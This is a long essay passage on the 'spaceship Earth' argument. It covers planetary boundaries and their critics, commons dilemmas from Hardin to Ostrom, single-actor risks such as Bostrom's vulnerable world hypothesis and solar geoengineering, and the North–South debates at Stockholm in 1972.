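In 2022 Linn Persson and colleagues were the first to judge that people had crossed this boundary, in *Outside the safe operating space of the planetary boundary for novel entities*. Without a single measurement to go on, they considered several kinds of evidence and concluded that companies were producing and releasing new substances faster than societies could test and monitor them. In 2023 Richardson and colleagues quantified the boundary by setting it at zero for substances that nobody has fully assessed. The practical proxy is the share of chemicals in use that nobody has tested properly.

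This share measures ignorance rather than damage. Testing a thousand harmless chemicals would improve it without removing any pollution, and a well-studied poison could keep leaking into rivers without making it worse. There is still a case for measuring ignorance, since it was the problem with the ozone-destroying chemicals. But with more than 350,000 chemicals registered worldwide, a boundary of zero was certain to count as crossed.

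In *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026) want to replace the zero boundary. They argue that zero is unattainable, and undesirable because societies rely on many of these substances. Unlike the other boundaries, it allows no risk, and it gives regulators no way to tell whether the problem is getting worse or which chemicals to tackle first. Co-authors Boris Sakschewski and Levke Caesar are also lead authors on the 2026 Planetary Health Check, which still lists the boundary as crossed.

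They propose measuring production, accumulation and effects separately. Production figures would include the volume of chemicals and waste. Accumulation measurements would cover remote places, such as polar regions and the deep sea, where pollution is hard to reverse. To measure effects, laboratories could expose living cells to samples of water or soil and see how hundreds of known and unknown substances act together. Production figures allow early action but give little information about harm, whereas tests of effects detect harm only after the substances have escaped. The group has not yet set boundaries for any of these measures, so the 2026 verdict remains a reasonable judgement about how far testing lags behind production, rather than a measurement like the 426 parts per million for carbon dioxide.

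The present measure would also almost entirely miss the risk from a single actor. A laboratory that released an engineered pathogen would hardly change the share of untested substances in the world. Jahnke and colleagues would move engineered organisms to the boundary for living things, but extinctions would rise only after such a disaster had happened.

### Boundaries without tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system shifts into a new state that is hard to reverse, as when a forest dries into grassland. In 2012 the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that favours technological answers to environmental problems, reviewed the evidence for global tipping points. Its review, *Planetary Boundaries*, accepts that they exist for the climate, and partly for ocean acidification, ozone and phosphorus, but finds none for land use, biodiversity, nitrogen, fresh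 water, aerosols or chemical pollution. Stricter limits on these would reduce damage, but crossing a limit would not shift the planet into a new state.

The ecologists Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018) make this objection for biodiversity in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*. They point out that the Polynesians who settled Hawaii about 1,500 years ago wiped out so many species that the world's extinction rate must have been exceptionally high for a time. They see no reason why those losses should have caused a global collapse, or why the speed of extinction should matter more than the number of species lost.

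Rockström, Richardson and the climate scientist Will Steffen replied as soon as the article appeared online. In the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017), they said they had never claimed that biodiversity has a global tipping point. A boundary is not a tipping point, and where they know of a tipping point, they place the boundary short of it.

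The 2015 version of the framework supports them on this. But Rockström had encouraged the misreading by writing in 2012 that the definitions all came from a common approach of identifying "non-linear change/tipping points". If most boundaries have no tipping point behind them, someone still has to explain why ten extinctions per million species a year is safe and twelve is not. In *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*, Montoya and his co-authors said they struggled to understand how the framework distinguishes tipping points from boundaries and the safe operating space.

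A planetary boundary can be useful even without a tipping point. The danger to pedestrians rises smoothly with the speed of cars, and a speed limit still saves lives. A council sets a limit of 30 miles an hour by weighing injuries against journey times. Planetary boundaries without thresholds are also chosen by weighing harms against other interests, rather than determined by physics.

Rockström's best defence is that forests, species and fresh water are "slow variables". Losing them gradually weakens an ecosystem's ability to recover from other shocks, and many regional collapses at the same time could add up to a global problem. The regional claim is well supported, for example by the drying of the Aral Sea, but there is less evidence for the global one. Discover's *New Ecology Paper Challenges "Tipping Point" Meme* describes a paper that found many ecosystems can recover from heavy human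 disturbance.

### Local damage and global totals

Another objection is that adding up local damage produces a misleading total. The Breakthrough Institute gives the example of nitrogen fertiliser. Farmers who use too much pollute groundwater and create dead zones in coastal seas, but farmers in many parts of Africa could grow much more food if they used more. Cutting fertiliser use in Africa would not help a polluted coast on another continent. The same is true of fresh water, since leaving water in a Norwegian river does not refill an Indian aquifer.

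Rockström accepted that people would have to translate the boundaries to the scales at which damage occurs and governments act. He defended a global view because the processes are connected: turning much of the Amazon forest into grassland would affect climate far beyond Brazil. This argument is strong for forests, which also store carbon, but weak for most wells. The current water measure counts the share of land with disturbed flows instead of adding up litres, so restraint in a wet country cannot cancel overuse in a dry one. However, it still combines problems that are mostly local.

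A global measure can also miss local damage. Aerosols are within the safe global limit, but over South Asia their optical depth, a measure of haze, is 0.32, above a proposed regional limit of 0.25. The haze is weakening the monsoon rains that billions of people depend on for food and water.

The objection is directly relevant to the spaceship argument. Carbon dioxide from any chimney spreads through the whole atmosphere, so no government acting alone can protect the air above its country, but it can often clean up its lakes on its own. Crossing a planetary boundary therefore shows that damage is widespread, but doesn't by itself show that the damage needs planetary rules.

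### Choosing where the line goes

Rockström conceded in 2012 that scientists cannot set a boundary from evidence alone. His group's range of uncertainty for carbon dioxide was then 350 to 550 parts per million, and he wrote that picking a point within it "is a social choice". The group chose 350 as a precaution. A society more willing to take risks could have chosen 550, and today's level of 426 would then count as safe.

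Shellenberger, Nordhaus and Blomqvist (2012), in *Beyond Planetary Boundaries*, concluded that any single number is partly arbitrary because it reflects the outcomes its authors prefer. They wanted scientists to offer several numbers and set out the benefits and drawbacks of each. Rockström and other researchers moved some way towards this in *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* (2023), which gave boundaries at several levels of likelihood instead of a single boundary for each process.

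Accepting 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide is a social choice, but it can still be a bad one, and it has become much harder to defend. Between January 2023 and September 2025, heat severe enough to bleach coral struck about 84 per cent of the world's reef area, even though carbon dioxide was more than 100 parts per million below that level. Scientists now set the high-risk line at 450.

The critics also question the Holocene as a standard. The Breakthrough Institute agrees that its climate suited people, but sees little evidence that its nitrogen levels or land cover did. Modern harvests depend on fertiliser, irrigation and cleared land, and human welfare has risen while most of the benefits that people get from ecosystems have declined. The point about harvests is good, although the boundaries allow some departure from Holocene conditions and do not require farmers to give up fertiliser.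 The rise in welfare is weaker evidence, because a family living on its savings can also become more comfortable every year until the money runs out. Boulding distinguished stocks from throughput to expose this problem.

Montoya and colleagues worry that a "safe" zone will tempt people to use it up. Rockström, Richardson and Steffen answer that extinctions are at least ten times above the boundary, which leaves no room to relax. They add that the same complaint would apply to the targets their critics praise, such as protecting 17 per cent of land and 10 per cent of the ocean. This is a fair reply, but a government can count its protected hectares much more easily than it can work out its contribution to the global extinction rate.

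### What a boundary does not settle

The framework sets limits for the planet as a whole but does not divide them among countries. Rockström called its implications for government "a research challenge in its own right" and said that nobody could turn it directly into policy.

Atmospheric carbon dioxide is 76 parts per million above the boundary of 350. One part per million is about 7.8 billion tonnes of the gas, so the excess is roughly 590 billion tonnes, or nearly 14 years of emissions at the 2026 rate. Countries still have 150 billion tonnes of emissions to divide under a 1.5°C target, but they used up their allowance under the 350 boundary in 1987. Under that boundary, they still have to decide who stops emitting first and who pays to remove the excess.

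Forests raise the same difficulty. The world has 64 per cent of its forest left, below the boundary of 75 per cent. Europeans cleared much of theirs centuries ago, while some tropical countries are clearing theirs now. The work of restoring forests could be divided equally per person, by past damage or by wealth. Each rule would assign the work to different people, and better measurements would not settle which is fair.

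The boundaries also don't specify what kind of rule to use. A government could tax fertiliser, ration it, or pay farmers to use it more precisely, and any of these could bring nitrogen use within the boundary. The two processes that improved did so in different ways. Repairing the ozone layer required a worldwide treaty, whereas much of the reduction in haze came from countries cleaning up the air their own citizens breathed.

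## Why separate actors damage a shared planet

Governments have known for decades that carbon dioxide warms the climate, yet its concentration in the air still rises every year. According to step 2 of the spaceship argument, this can happen without anyone being ignorant or wicked, because sensible people will keep doing something harmful when they get the benefit and everyone shares the harm.

### One hundred countries

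Suppose that 100 countries can each carry on a polluting activity. A country that does so gains 3 units and causes 10 units of damage, spread equally across all 100. Its own share of that damage is 0.1, so polluting leaves it 2.9 better off. This holds whatever the others do, because the damage it suffers from their pollution is the same either way. All 100 therefore pollute. Total damage is 1,000, so each country bears 10 and, after its gain of 3, ends at minus 7. If none had polluted, each would have ended at zero.

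Every government in this example has calculated correctly, so better information would not change their decisions. If one public-spirited government refrained on its own, it would lose 2.9 and every other country would gain 0.1.

An agreement among only some of the countries helps its members less than it helps those that stay out. If 31 countries stopped together, each would give up 3 and avoid damage of 3.1, ending at minus 6.9 instead of minus 7. The 69 that carried on would end at minus 3.9 without giving up anything. If 60 stopped, each of those would end at minus 4 and each outsider at minus 1, and any member that left the agreement would gain 2.9. In the 1990s the economist Scott Barrett showed that treaties tend to stay small or require little of their members when the shared benefit is the only reason to take part.

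The result depends on how widely the damage spreads. A country that suffered more than 30 per cent of the damage it caused would stop voluntarily, which helps to explain why governments clean up the smog in their own cities. A tax of just over 2.9 would also stop every country, but 100 sovereign countries have no common authority to collect it.

### Hardin's pasture

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, described a herdsman deciding whether to add an animal to a pasture that is open to everyone. He gains nearly 1 unit of utility because he keeps all the proceeds when he sells it. The extra grazing causes a total loss of about 1 unit, but he bears only a fraction of that because all the herdsmen share it. So he keeps adding animals, and so do the others. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." He took the scenario from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster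 Lloyd, and he thought pollution was the same problem in reverse, because people put sewage or fumes into a shared resource instead of taking something out.

Hardin did not believe that appeals to conscience would help, because people who hear them suspect they will look like simpletons if they hold back while others carry on. He preferred measures like the parking meter, which lets people park for as long as they like but makes it increasingly expensive. He called such arrangements "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by the majority of the people affected, and he counted taxes among them. For land, he thought private property worked well enough despite its injustice. Nobody can easily fence off air and water, so for those he wanted laws or taxes that would make treating waste cheaper than dumping it. Boulding had recommended the same kind of tax two years earlier.

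Hardin's main concern was population, and pollution was secondary. He wanted people to give up the freedom to decide how many children to have. He thought voluntary restraint would disappear over generations, since people who heeded the appeal would leave fewer descendants. But the average number of births per woman worldwide has fallen from about five in 1968 to a little over two, and apart from China's one-child policy, most of the fall happened without compulsion. His analogy was weak from the start, because parents, unlike the herdsman, bear much of the burden of each addition themselves.

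Hardin's remedy suits pollution much better, but it needs a majority that can bind a minority. A town council can install parking meters even if some drivers object, but most of the world's states cannot impose a tax on the rest. Hardin later turned to his lifeboat essays. Roth associates their language with selecting among the planet's people instead of controlling the planet.

### Groups that manage without a sovereign

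Hardin's herdsmen never talk to each other, but the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying resource users who do. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999) argue that users of a shared resource can change their own situation, since people have been making rules for pastures, fisheries and canals for thousands of years. They accept that the ruin Hardin described is real where nobody limits access, but deny that it is inevitable.

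One of their cases concerns grassland in northern Asia. Mongolia let its herders keep their traditional group ownership and move long distances between seasonal pastures. Russia and China set up state collectives with permanent settlements, and China later divided the land among households. About three quarters of the Russian pasture and more than a third of the Chinese pasture had degraded, compared with a tenth of the Mongolian. State control and private ownership, the two solutions people usually draw from Hardin, had both done worse than group ownership.

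Irrigation in Nepal gives a closer comparison. Ostrom and colleagues report on 97 canal systems owned by farmers and 21 owned by the government. They measured how intensively farmers cropped the land, with 100 per cent meaning all of it was in full use for one season. At the far end of the canals, where water arrives last, cropping intensity was 237 per cent in the farmers' systems and 182 per cent in the government's. The farmers had built with mud, stones and trees, while the government used concrete and steel. The farmers' systems still did better after allowing for system size, the slope of the land, differences in farmers' incomes and other sources of water. At Chiregad, engineers replaced five of the farmers' systems with a modern one, which has never reliably supplied more than two of the five villages.

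These comparisons leave out groups that never managed to organise, so they may make self-government look more successful than it is. Laboratory experiments avoid that problem. Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker gave groups of eight people tokens to put either into an investment with a fixed return or into a shared resource that paid less per token as more people used it. A group earned the most when it put 36 tokens into the shared resource. In theory, self-interested players would put in 64, and groups that could not communicate put in even more. Players who could meet and talk between rounds did much better, although nothing forced them to keep their promises. Groups that talked and chose to set up their own fines earned 90 per cent of the maximum.

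Rules imposed from outside can protect a shared resource less well than conversation among its users. Juan-Camilo Cárdenas and colleagues ran a similar game in Colombian villages whose people depended on nearby forests. In five villages the players could talk. In five others they faced a limit on time spent in the forest, with a one in 16 chance of being inspected and penalized for exceeding it. The players with the limit took more from the forest than those who had only talked. A rule that people don't expect to be enforced may weaken the restraint they would otherwise have shown.

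Hardin's argument holds for strangers who cannot communicate, but he wrongly applied it to everyone who shares a resource. This weakens steps 2 and 3 of the spaceship argument. Most of Ostrom's successful cases still needed common rules, but the users often made those rules themselves, and no ruler governed them.

### Ostrom's conditions at planetary scale

Ostrom looked for specific rules that all the successful groups shared and found none. They did share more general features, which she summarised in 1990 as eight conditions. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, considered whether each would apply to resources that the whole world shares.

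| Ostrom's condition | Does it carry over, according to Stern? | Main difficulty for the planet |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | No | The atmosphere has no edge, and everyone uses it |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Possibly | Conditions vary enormously, and no world authority enforces rules |
| Most users help to make the rules | Yes | There are billions of users, and those who gain are often not those who lose |
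| Monitors answer to the users | Yes | Monitors may depend on polluters for money and data |
| Penalties start small and grow | Yes | Offenders and victims may live in different countries or centuries |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Yes | The parties share no political system |
| Higher authorities let users make rules | Yes | Local users can push their costs onto outsiders |
| Layers of organisation, from local to large | Yes | Local bodies may need knowledge and money from above |

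Stern's "yes" means that a condition is still worth having, whether or not anyone has met it. For the planet, the lack of a boundary does the most damage, because a village can keep the benefit of its restraint by shutting out strangers, but a country that cuts its emissions cannot stop other countries from sharing the benefit.

Shared resources also differ in who is harmed by their misuse. Nepalese farmers who let a canal silt up lose their own rice, but much of the harm from carbon dioxide reaches people on other continents or in later generations, who have no say in how much is emitted. This harm is also an accidental result of driving or heating a house. Fishermen know they are taking fish, but drivers have no similar daily reminder of their effect on the atmosphere.

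Ostrom and colleagues also noted that a treaty binds only the states that agree to it, so a reluctant government can hold out for special privileges before joining. They added that people who ruined a local resource could once move to another and learn from the mistake, while "we have only one globe with which to experiment." Carbon dioxide makes such learning especially slow because its effects last at least a thousand years.

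Billions of people affect the atmosphere, but fewer than 200 governments decide most of the rules, and a small number of them account for most emissions. Governments know each other, meet every year and can observe much of what the others do. In these respects they are more like Ostrom's villagers than Hardin's herdsmen, who do not communicate. But they lack an agreed system of fines and a shared interest in the outcome. Ostrom proposed sharing the work among many overlapping bodies, an arrangement called polycentric governance.

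### Warnings aboard the Titanic

Actors can also do damage when their interests coincide, because they misjudge a danger. The Beijer Institute's *Titanic lessons for Spaceship Earth* (2024) summarises a paper in which Therese Lindahl and colleagues compare environmental policy with the Titanic's 1912 voyage. The crew received several iceberg warnings but did not take enough precautions. Everyone on board would have preferred to avoid the ice, so Hardin's argument does not explain the collision.

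Lindahl's team blames the *Titanic* disaster on overconfidence, a failure to imagine that it could happen and misplaced priorities, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Titanic can teach us how to protect nature* (2024). The team also finds encouraging behaviour on the ship, including empathy, altruism and large-scale coordination. The researchers then studied nine international organisations, including the World Health Organization, the International Monetary Fund, Amnesty International and FIFA. They recommend that such organisations provide standards, ways to coordinate, well-chosen information and simpler rules for people to follow.

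One shipwreck cannot establish how governments behave, and the Titanic comparison is awkward for anyone who wants a captain for Spaceship Earth. The Titanic's captain had full authority over the crew and the engines, and the ship still hit the iceberg. Unified command removes the conflict between separate interests but does not reduce overconfidence.

An experiment by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) gives better evidence about behaviour near a limit. Groups of ten people could prevent a large loss if together they contributed enough money. Most groups succeeded when they knew exactly how much was needed, but nearly all fell short when they knew only a range, because each player was tempted to hope that a little less would be enough. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made hardly any difference. Most planetary boundaries are uncertain in the same way as the amount needed in the experiment.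 Publishing a number may still encourage cooperation if governments treat it as exact.

### When one actor is enough

When any single actor can cause serious harm, the risk grows with the number of actors. If each of 100 laboratories or states independently has a 10 per cent chance of releasing something very harmful over some period, the probability that none of them does so is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.00003. The probability of at least one release is therefore about 99.997 per cent.

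Now suppose rules bind some of them perfectly and leave the rest as they were. The table compares the effect on this risk with the effect on pollution, the earlier example.

| Actors bound by the rules | Cumulative damage that remains | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.997% |
| 50 | 50% | 99.5% |
| 90 | 10% | 65% |
| 99 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% |

Rules that cover 90 actors remove 90 per cent of the pollution but still leave a 65 per cent chance of a release, because they don't cover the other ten. The rules must also work very well on the actors they do cover. If they cut each covered actor's chance of a release to 1 per cent instead of zero, the overall chance is 86 per cent.

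The 10 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the overall risk depends heavily on it. If something made the release so difficult that each of the 100 had about a 0.1 per cent chance of causing it, the overall risk would be 10 per cent even if none of them were bound. Making a dangerous act harder for everyone can achieve as much as near-perfect obedience. This matters for laboratories that depend on a few suppliers, and perhaps for companies that develop advanced AI.

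A global public good benefits every country, whether or not that country helped to provide it. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts these goods by whose effort they depend on. Cutting emissions depends on everyone's combined effort, so each contribution counts and countries are constantly tempted to free ride. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort. One country with a suitable rocket would be enough, and it would have a strong reason to act because it would save itself.

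Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, since the disease could spread again from the last country that had it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Outsiders could help the countries that lagged behind, and those countries also wanted to be rid of the disease. Barrett also discusses mutual restraint, where safety depends on countries not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Preventing the deliberate release of a pathogen combines the worst features of both, because a single failure is enough to defeat the effort and the actor who matters may not want help.

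### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anybody can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In fact a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but nobody knew that until physicists had studied the question. If bombs had been easy to make, somebody would have used one out of hatred, for extortion or to see what would happen. A ban on nuclear physics would eventually have failed, because scientists elsewhere would have made the same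 discovery.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so would greatly harm them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

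Bostrom's categories partly match the two kinds of risk in the spaceship argument. A very destructive technology that small groups can easily use is a single-actor risk, and his hypothetical "worse global warming", in which many slightly harmful acts add up to a catastrophe, is a cumulative one. He adds two cases that fit neither kind neatly. In one, a nuclear first strike could safely disarm the enemy, so each side would be tempted to attack first. A single state would cause the disaster, but it would be acting from ordinary self-interest, so a treaty or a change in weapons could remove the temptation.

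He also describes accidents that no agreement would prevent, because everyone involved believes the technology is safe. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Nine years earlier, their predecessors had relied on calculations that happened to be right when they ruled out the possibility that the first atomic explosion would set the atmosphere on fire.

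Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He has little hope of halting invention or changing everyone's motives, which leaves much stronger global governance and preventive policing. He says a general defence against weapons that individuals could make would require ubiquitous real-time surveillance, in some scenarios before anyone invents the weapon. As an illustration, he describes a tag that everyone would wear, with cameras and microphones, and software that would search the recordings for suspicious behaviour.

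The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also warns that policy built around extreme cases tends to be bad, just as hard cases make bad law. The lack of data is a fair objection to claims that the danger is already growing, but a weaker one to the hypothesis itself, since a single unprecedented invention would not show up beforehand as a trend.

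Surveillance also has more serious problems. A government that could watch everyone continuously could suppress any opposition, and the monitoring would not restrain its rulers, who would have the greatest power to do harm. Constant surveillance might also drive some otherwise peaceful people to violence. It would also make many mistakes. In a world of more than 8 billion people, a system that wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day would produce about 800,000 daily false alarms.

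Bostrom does not recommend general surveillance outright, and he accepts that narrower measures could deal with a limited set of dangers. In biology, for example, authorities could check the staff of high-risk laboratories, and a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order so that nobody needed a synthesis machine at home. Such measures control the scarce step and leave most people alone. But they work only for dangers that somebody has already foreseen, while general surveillance is meant to catch the others too. Even so, a permanent police state would do great and certain harm to protect against an invention that may not exist.

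### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The best-known method would use aircraft to spray sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny reflective droplets. Volcanoes do this naturally. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released roughly 15 million tonnes in 1991 and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two.

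Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner (2018) estimated the cost of a modest programme to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Developing a suitable high-altitude aircraft would cost about 3.5 billion dollars, and operations would average about 2.25 billion dollars a year over the first 15 years. Dozens of countries could afford that, and so could a few companies and individuals. Cutting the world's emissions costs far more and needs many countries to act.

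In Barrett's terms, cooling the planet depends on a single best effort, like deflecting an asteroid. But everyone wants the asteroid to miss, while governments would disagree about how cool the planet should be. Wagner and the economist Martin Weitzman therefore call the country that wants the most cooling a "free driver", because it can use geoengineering to set the temperature for everybody. Emissions present the opposite problem, since countries are tempted to do too little and let others pay.

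The side effects would also be uneven. Spraying mainly in the north would shift tropical rain southwards and could bring drought to the Sahel. The oceans would keep acidifying, because spraying doesn't remove carbon dioxide. If the spraying stopped suddenly after some decades, the warming it had masked would return within years.

A government might cause harm even with good intentions. When any one of many actors can take a step alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it, a problem that Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call the "unilateralist's curse". If each of 100 governments had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging that cooling the planet would do more good than harm, at least one would almost certainly make that mistake. In practice the chance would be lower, because the governments would consult much of the same science and their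 errors would overlap.

Geoengineering is easier to govern than a pathogen. A release of germs may be over before anyone notices, whereas Smith and Wagner's programme would need about 4,000 flights in its first year and 60,000 a year by the fifteenth. Nobody could hide that many flights, and the cooling would fade within a year or two of the last one. Other states would have time to protest, impose sanctions or close their airspace. A small country or a company would therefore be less free to act than the low price suggests, though a nuclear power would be much harder to stop.

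Private ventures already exist. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to customers. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate. Mexico's government responded in January 2023 by announcing that it would prohibit such experiments, and the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company in 2025. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised 60 million dollars in 2025 to develop its own reflective particle and the equipment to spread it. It says it would deploy them only for governments.

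Stardust's promise is voluntary, and little law backs it up. As of 2026, states have no treaty specifically for solar geoengineering. A 1977 convention prohibits changing the environment as a weapon but does not cover peaceful cooling. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called on governments not to allow geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, except for small studies, until science and effective international controls could justify it. That decision is not binding, and the United States does not belong to the convention. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, governments could not agree even on Switzerland's proposal that experts study the subject.

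Domestic rules differ widely. Tennessee and Florida have banned releases intended to alter the weather or sunlight, while the United Kingdom is funding research that includes small outdoor trials. A 1971 US law requires anyone who tries to modify the weather to report it to the federal government, but does not require them to get permission. An American company that wanted to begin cooling the planet would face aviation and pollution rules and bans in some states, but people outside the United States would have no vote on its plans.

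## How the comparison was used in policy debates

Unlike writers, diplomats who compared the Earth to a spaceship needed other governments to agree. In negotiations, those governments argued much more about what each country would have to give up, and which would go first, than about whether the planet was finite.

### Stevenson's "little space ship"

In 1963, Boulding applied the comparison to disarmament. According to Viewpoint Magazine, he called humanity "the crew of this overcrowded spaceship" and argued that nuclear weapons gave everyone aboard a common interest. Adlai Stevenson used the comparison in a speech on poverty to the UN Economic and Social Council in Geneva on 9 July 1965. In the text published by the McLean County Museum of History, the ship appears only in the last of the speech's twelve parts.

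He began with the gap between countries. The industrial nations, capitalist and communist together, had a quarter of the world's people and three quarters of its trade, production and investment, so the average person there produced nine times as much as the average person elsewhere. Incomes per head in the rich countries were growing by at least 3 per cent a year. In many of the poorest, population growth had cancelled out nearly all the gains.

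Stevenson supported continued economic growth in rich countries and did not ask anyone to consume less. He said that Americans could not see an end to this growth, and "we certainly do not want" one. He wanted rich countries to give more aid, open their markets, steady the export earnings of poor countries, pay for research into poverty and help to slow population growth. He also wanted to raise the UN's target for technical aid above 150 million dollars a year and almost triple its target for food aid. He proposed that the UN begin to run some projects itself, such as a world weather watch with satellites and floating stations.

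Stevenson liked specialised bodies of this kind because they "bypass the obstacle of sovereignty". States joined them when it suited them, and "nobody has to play who doesn't want to play." Such voluntary membership is very different from common rules for a crew. When he came to the "little space ship", with its "vulnerable reserve of air and soil", he argued that it could not travel safely "half fortunate, half miserable". The phrasing echoes Abraham Lincoln's warning that the United States could not endure half slave and half free, and Stevenson, like Lincoln, feared division more than shortage.

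The disagreements in Geneva were about institutions. According to the UN Economic and Social Council's record of its *1375th meeting* (1965), Britain had suggested a voluntary fund for industrial development, and Iraq's representative, Adnan Pachachi, wanted a new agency. Stevenson preferred to put the money through the existing UN programme. He also objected to governments raising colonial disputes in technical bodies, a position that former colonies would soon challenge.

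Stevenson died five days later. The UN merged its two aid programmes that year, as he had urged, and the World Meteorological Organization set up the weather watch, which still operates. But no rich country took on a legal duty to give a particular amount of aid.

### Stockholm and the price of restraint

Maurice Strong, the Canadian who ran the UN Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm in June 1972, asked Barbara Ward and the microbiologist René Dubos to write a book for it. They consulted 152 people in 58 countries for *Only One Earth* (1972, reissued 1983), whose subtitle, *The Care and Maintenance of a Small Planet*, resembles the title of a ship's manual. According to EBSCO's *Ward and Dubos Publish Only One Earth*, they blamed urbanisation, pollution and production for profit, and called for international cooperation. The film based on the book was titled *Survival of Spaceship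 Earth*, according to the STEPS Centre's *UN Conference on the Human Environment, Stockholm*.

In 1970 the American diplomat George Kennan had proposed something much stronger, which Viewpoint Magazine describes as a single authority to protect the high seas, the stratosphere, outer space and perhaps the polar regions. Its legitimacy would come from science, and he trusted the Soviet Academy of Sciences to take part in good faith. The Soviet Union and most of its allies stayed away from the Stockholm conference because East Germany had not received a full invitation.

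Distrust among poorer countries was a more serious threat to the conference. Many of their governments suspected that rich countries, having industrialised without restraint, now wanted to restrain everyone else. Strong brought experts together at Founex in Switzerland in June 1971 to address this suspicion. UNEP's *In Defence of the Earth* (1981) reprints their report.

The Founex experts argued that rich countries had damaged their surroundings by developing, while most people in poor countries suffered from bad water, housing, sanitation and food because their countries had not developed enough. They considered development "essentially a cure" for these problems, though an imperfect one, and warned that dams, pesticides, factories and growing cities would bring the problems of rich countries with them.

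The experts also worked out how environmental policy in rich countries could hurt poor ones through trade. Strict product standards might shut out poor countries' exports, and cleaner factories would charge them more for machines. Recycling would reduce demand for the raw materials they sold, so Boulding's closed loop would help copper importers but hurt exporters. Poor countries might also gain if buyers went back from synthetic to natural materials or if polluting industries moved south. The experts asked rich countries to provide additional aid to cover the extra costs, and not to use the environment as an excuse for protecting their own producers.

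Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, put the case more sharply in the speech reprinted as *Looking back at Stockholm 1972*, saying that the rich "look askance at our continuing poverty" while warning poor countries against the methods that had made them rich. She added that part of that wealth had come from the resources and labour of colonies. She described young people in India's north-east who complained that the government, by protecting tribal customs, was preserving them as museum pieces while everyone else modernised. Poor countries, she suggested, could say the same to rich ones. The Hindu's *Mrs. Gandhi's speech at the UN* (2022), a reprint of its report from the time, records that the delegates of 114 nations gave her a standing ovation.

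The most famous line of Indira Gandhi's 1972 Stockholm speech was "Are not poverty and need the greatest polluters?" The Wire found that the line was missing from a draft in the papers of her adviser P. N. Haksar, so she probably added it in the last few days. It also notes that many people have quoted her question as a statement. She gave the example of people living near forests, who would keep poaching and stripping the vegetation until they had jobs. She was not accusing the poor of doing most of the damage. In the same speech, she said that each additional person in an affluent country consumed and polluted as much as many additional people in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

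Gandhi objected to a version of the spaceship framing in which people who had consumed little would share equally in the restraint, but she did not reject the framing itself. "There is no alternative to a cooperative approach on a global scale," she said.

The argument that development solves environmental problems is strong for dirty water and malnutrition, because money can pay for pipes and food. It is much weaker for carbon dioxide emissions, which usually rise with income. India is now the world's third-largest emitter, but its fossil emissions are only about 2 tonnes a year per person, compared with about 14 in the United States. Indira Gandhi's complaint about unequal shares is therefore still reasonable.

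### What Stockholm adopted

The 26 principles in the United Nations report on the conference gave poorer countries much of what they wanted. Governments declared that environmental policies should not hold back development, that poor countries should receive extra money on request to pay for safeguards, and that the standards of the most advanced countries might be wrong for others. They also wrote that "of all things in the world, people are the most precious", a phrase Mao Zedong had used in 1949. People who saw the planet mainly as an overcrowded vessel were unlikely to put it that way.

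Newly independent states had pressed for control of their own minerals and forests since the 1950s, and in 1962 the General Assembly recognised "permanent sovereignty over natural resources". Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration confirmed that states have a sovereign right to exploit their resources under their own environmental policies. It also made them responsible for ensuring that activities they control do not damage other states or areas outside any state's territory. This right and this responsibility are much harder to reconcile when a country warms the global climate by clearing its own forest than when a factory poisons a river at the border.

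In the principle closest to Boulding's argument, governments agreed to halt releases of toxic substances in quantities too large for the environment to render harmless, but they gave no figures and named nobody to check. The conference led to the creation of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) in Nairobi, which monitors environmental conditions and helps governments negotiate. It depends mostly on voluntary contributions and cannot give orders to states.

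The Stockholm Declaration was voluntary, but in 1996 the International Court of Justice held that the duty to respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control had become part of international law. That makes Principle 21, which contains this duty, the conference's most important legal legacy. The principle restrains damage across borders but does not limit the world's total use of resources.

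### Inner and outer limits

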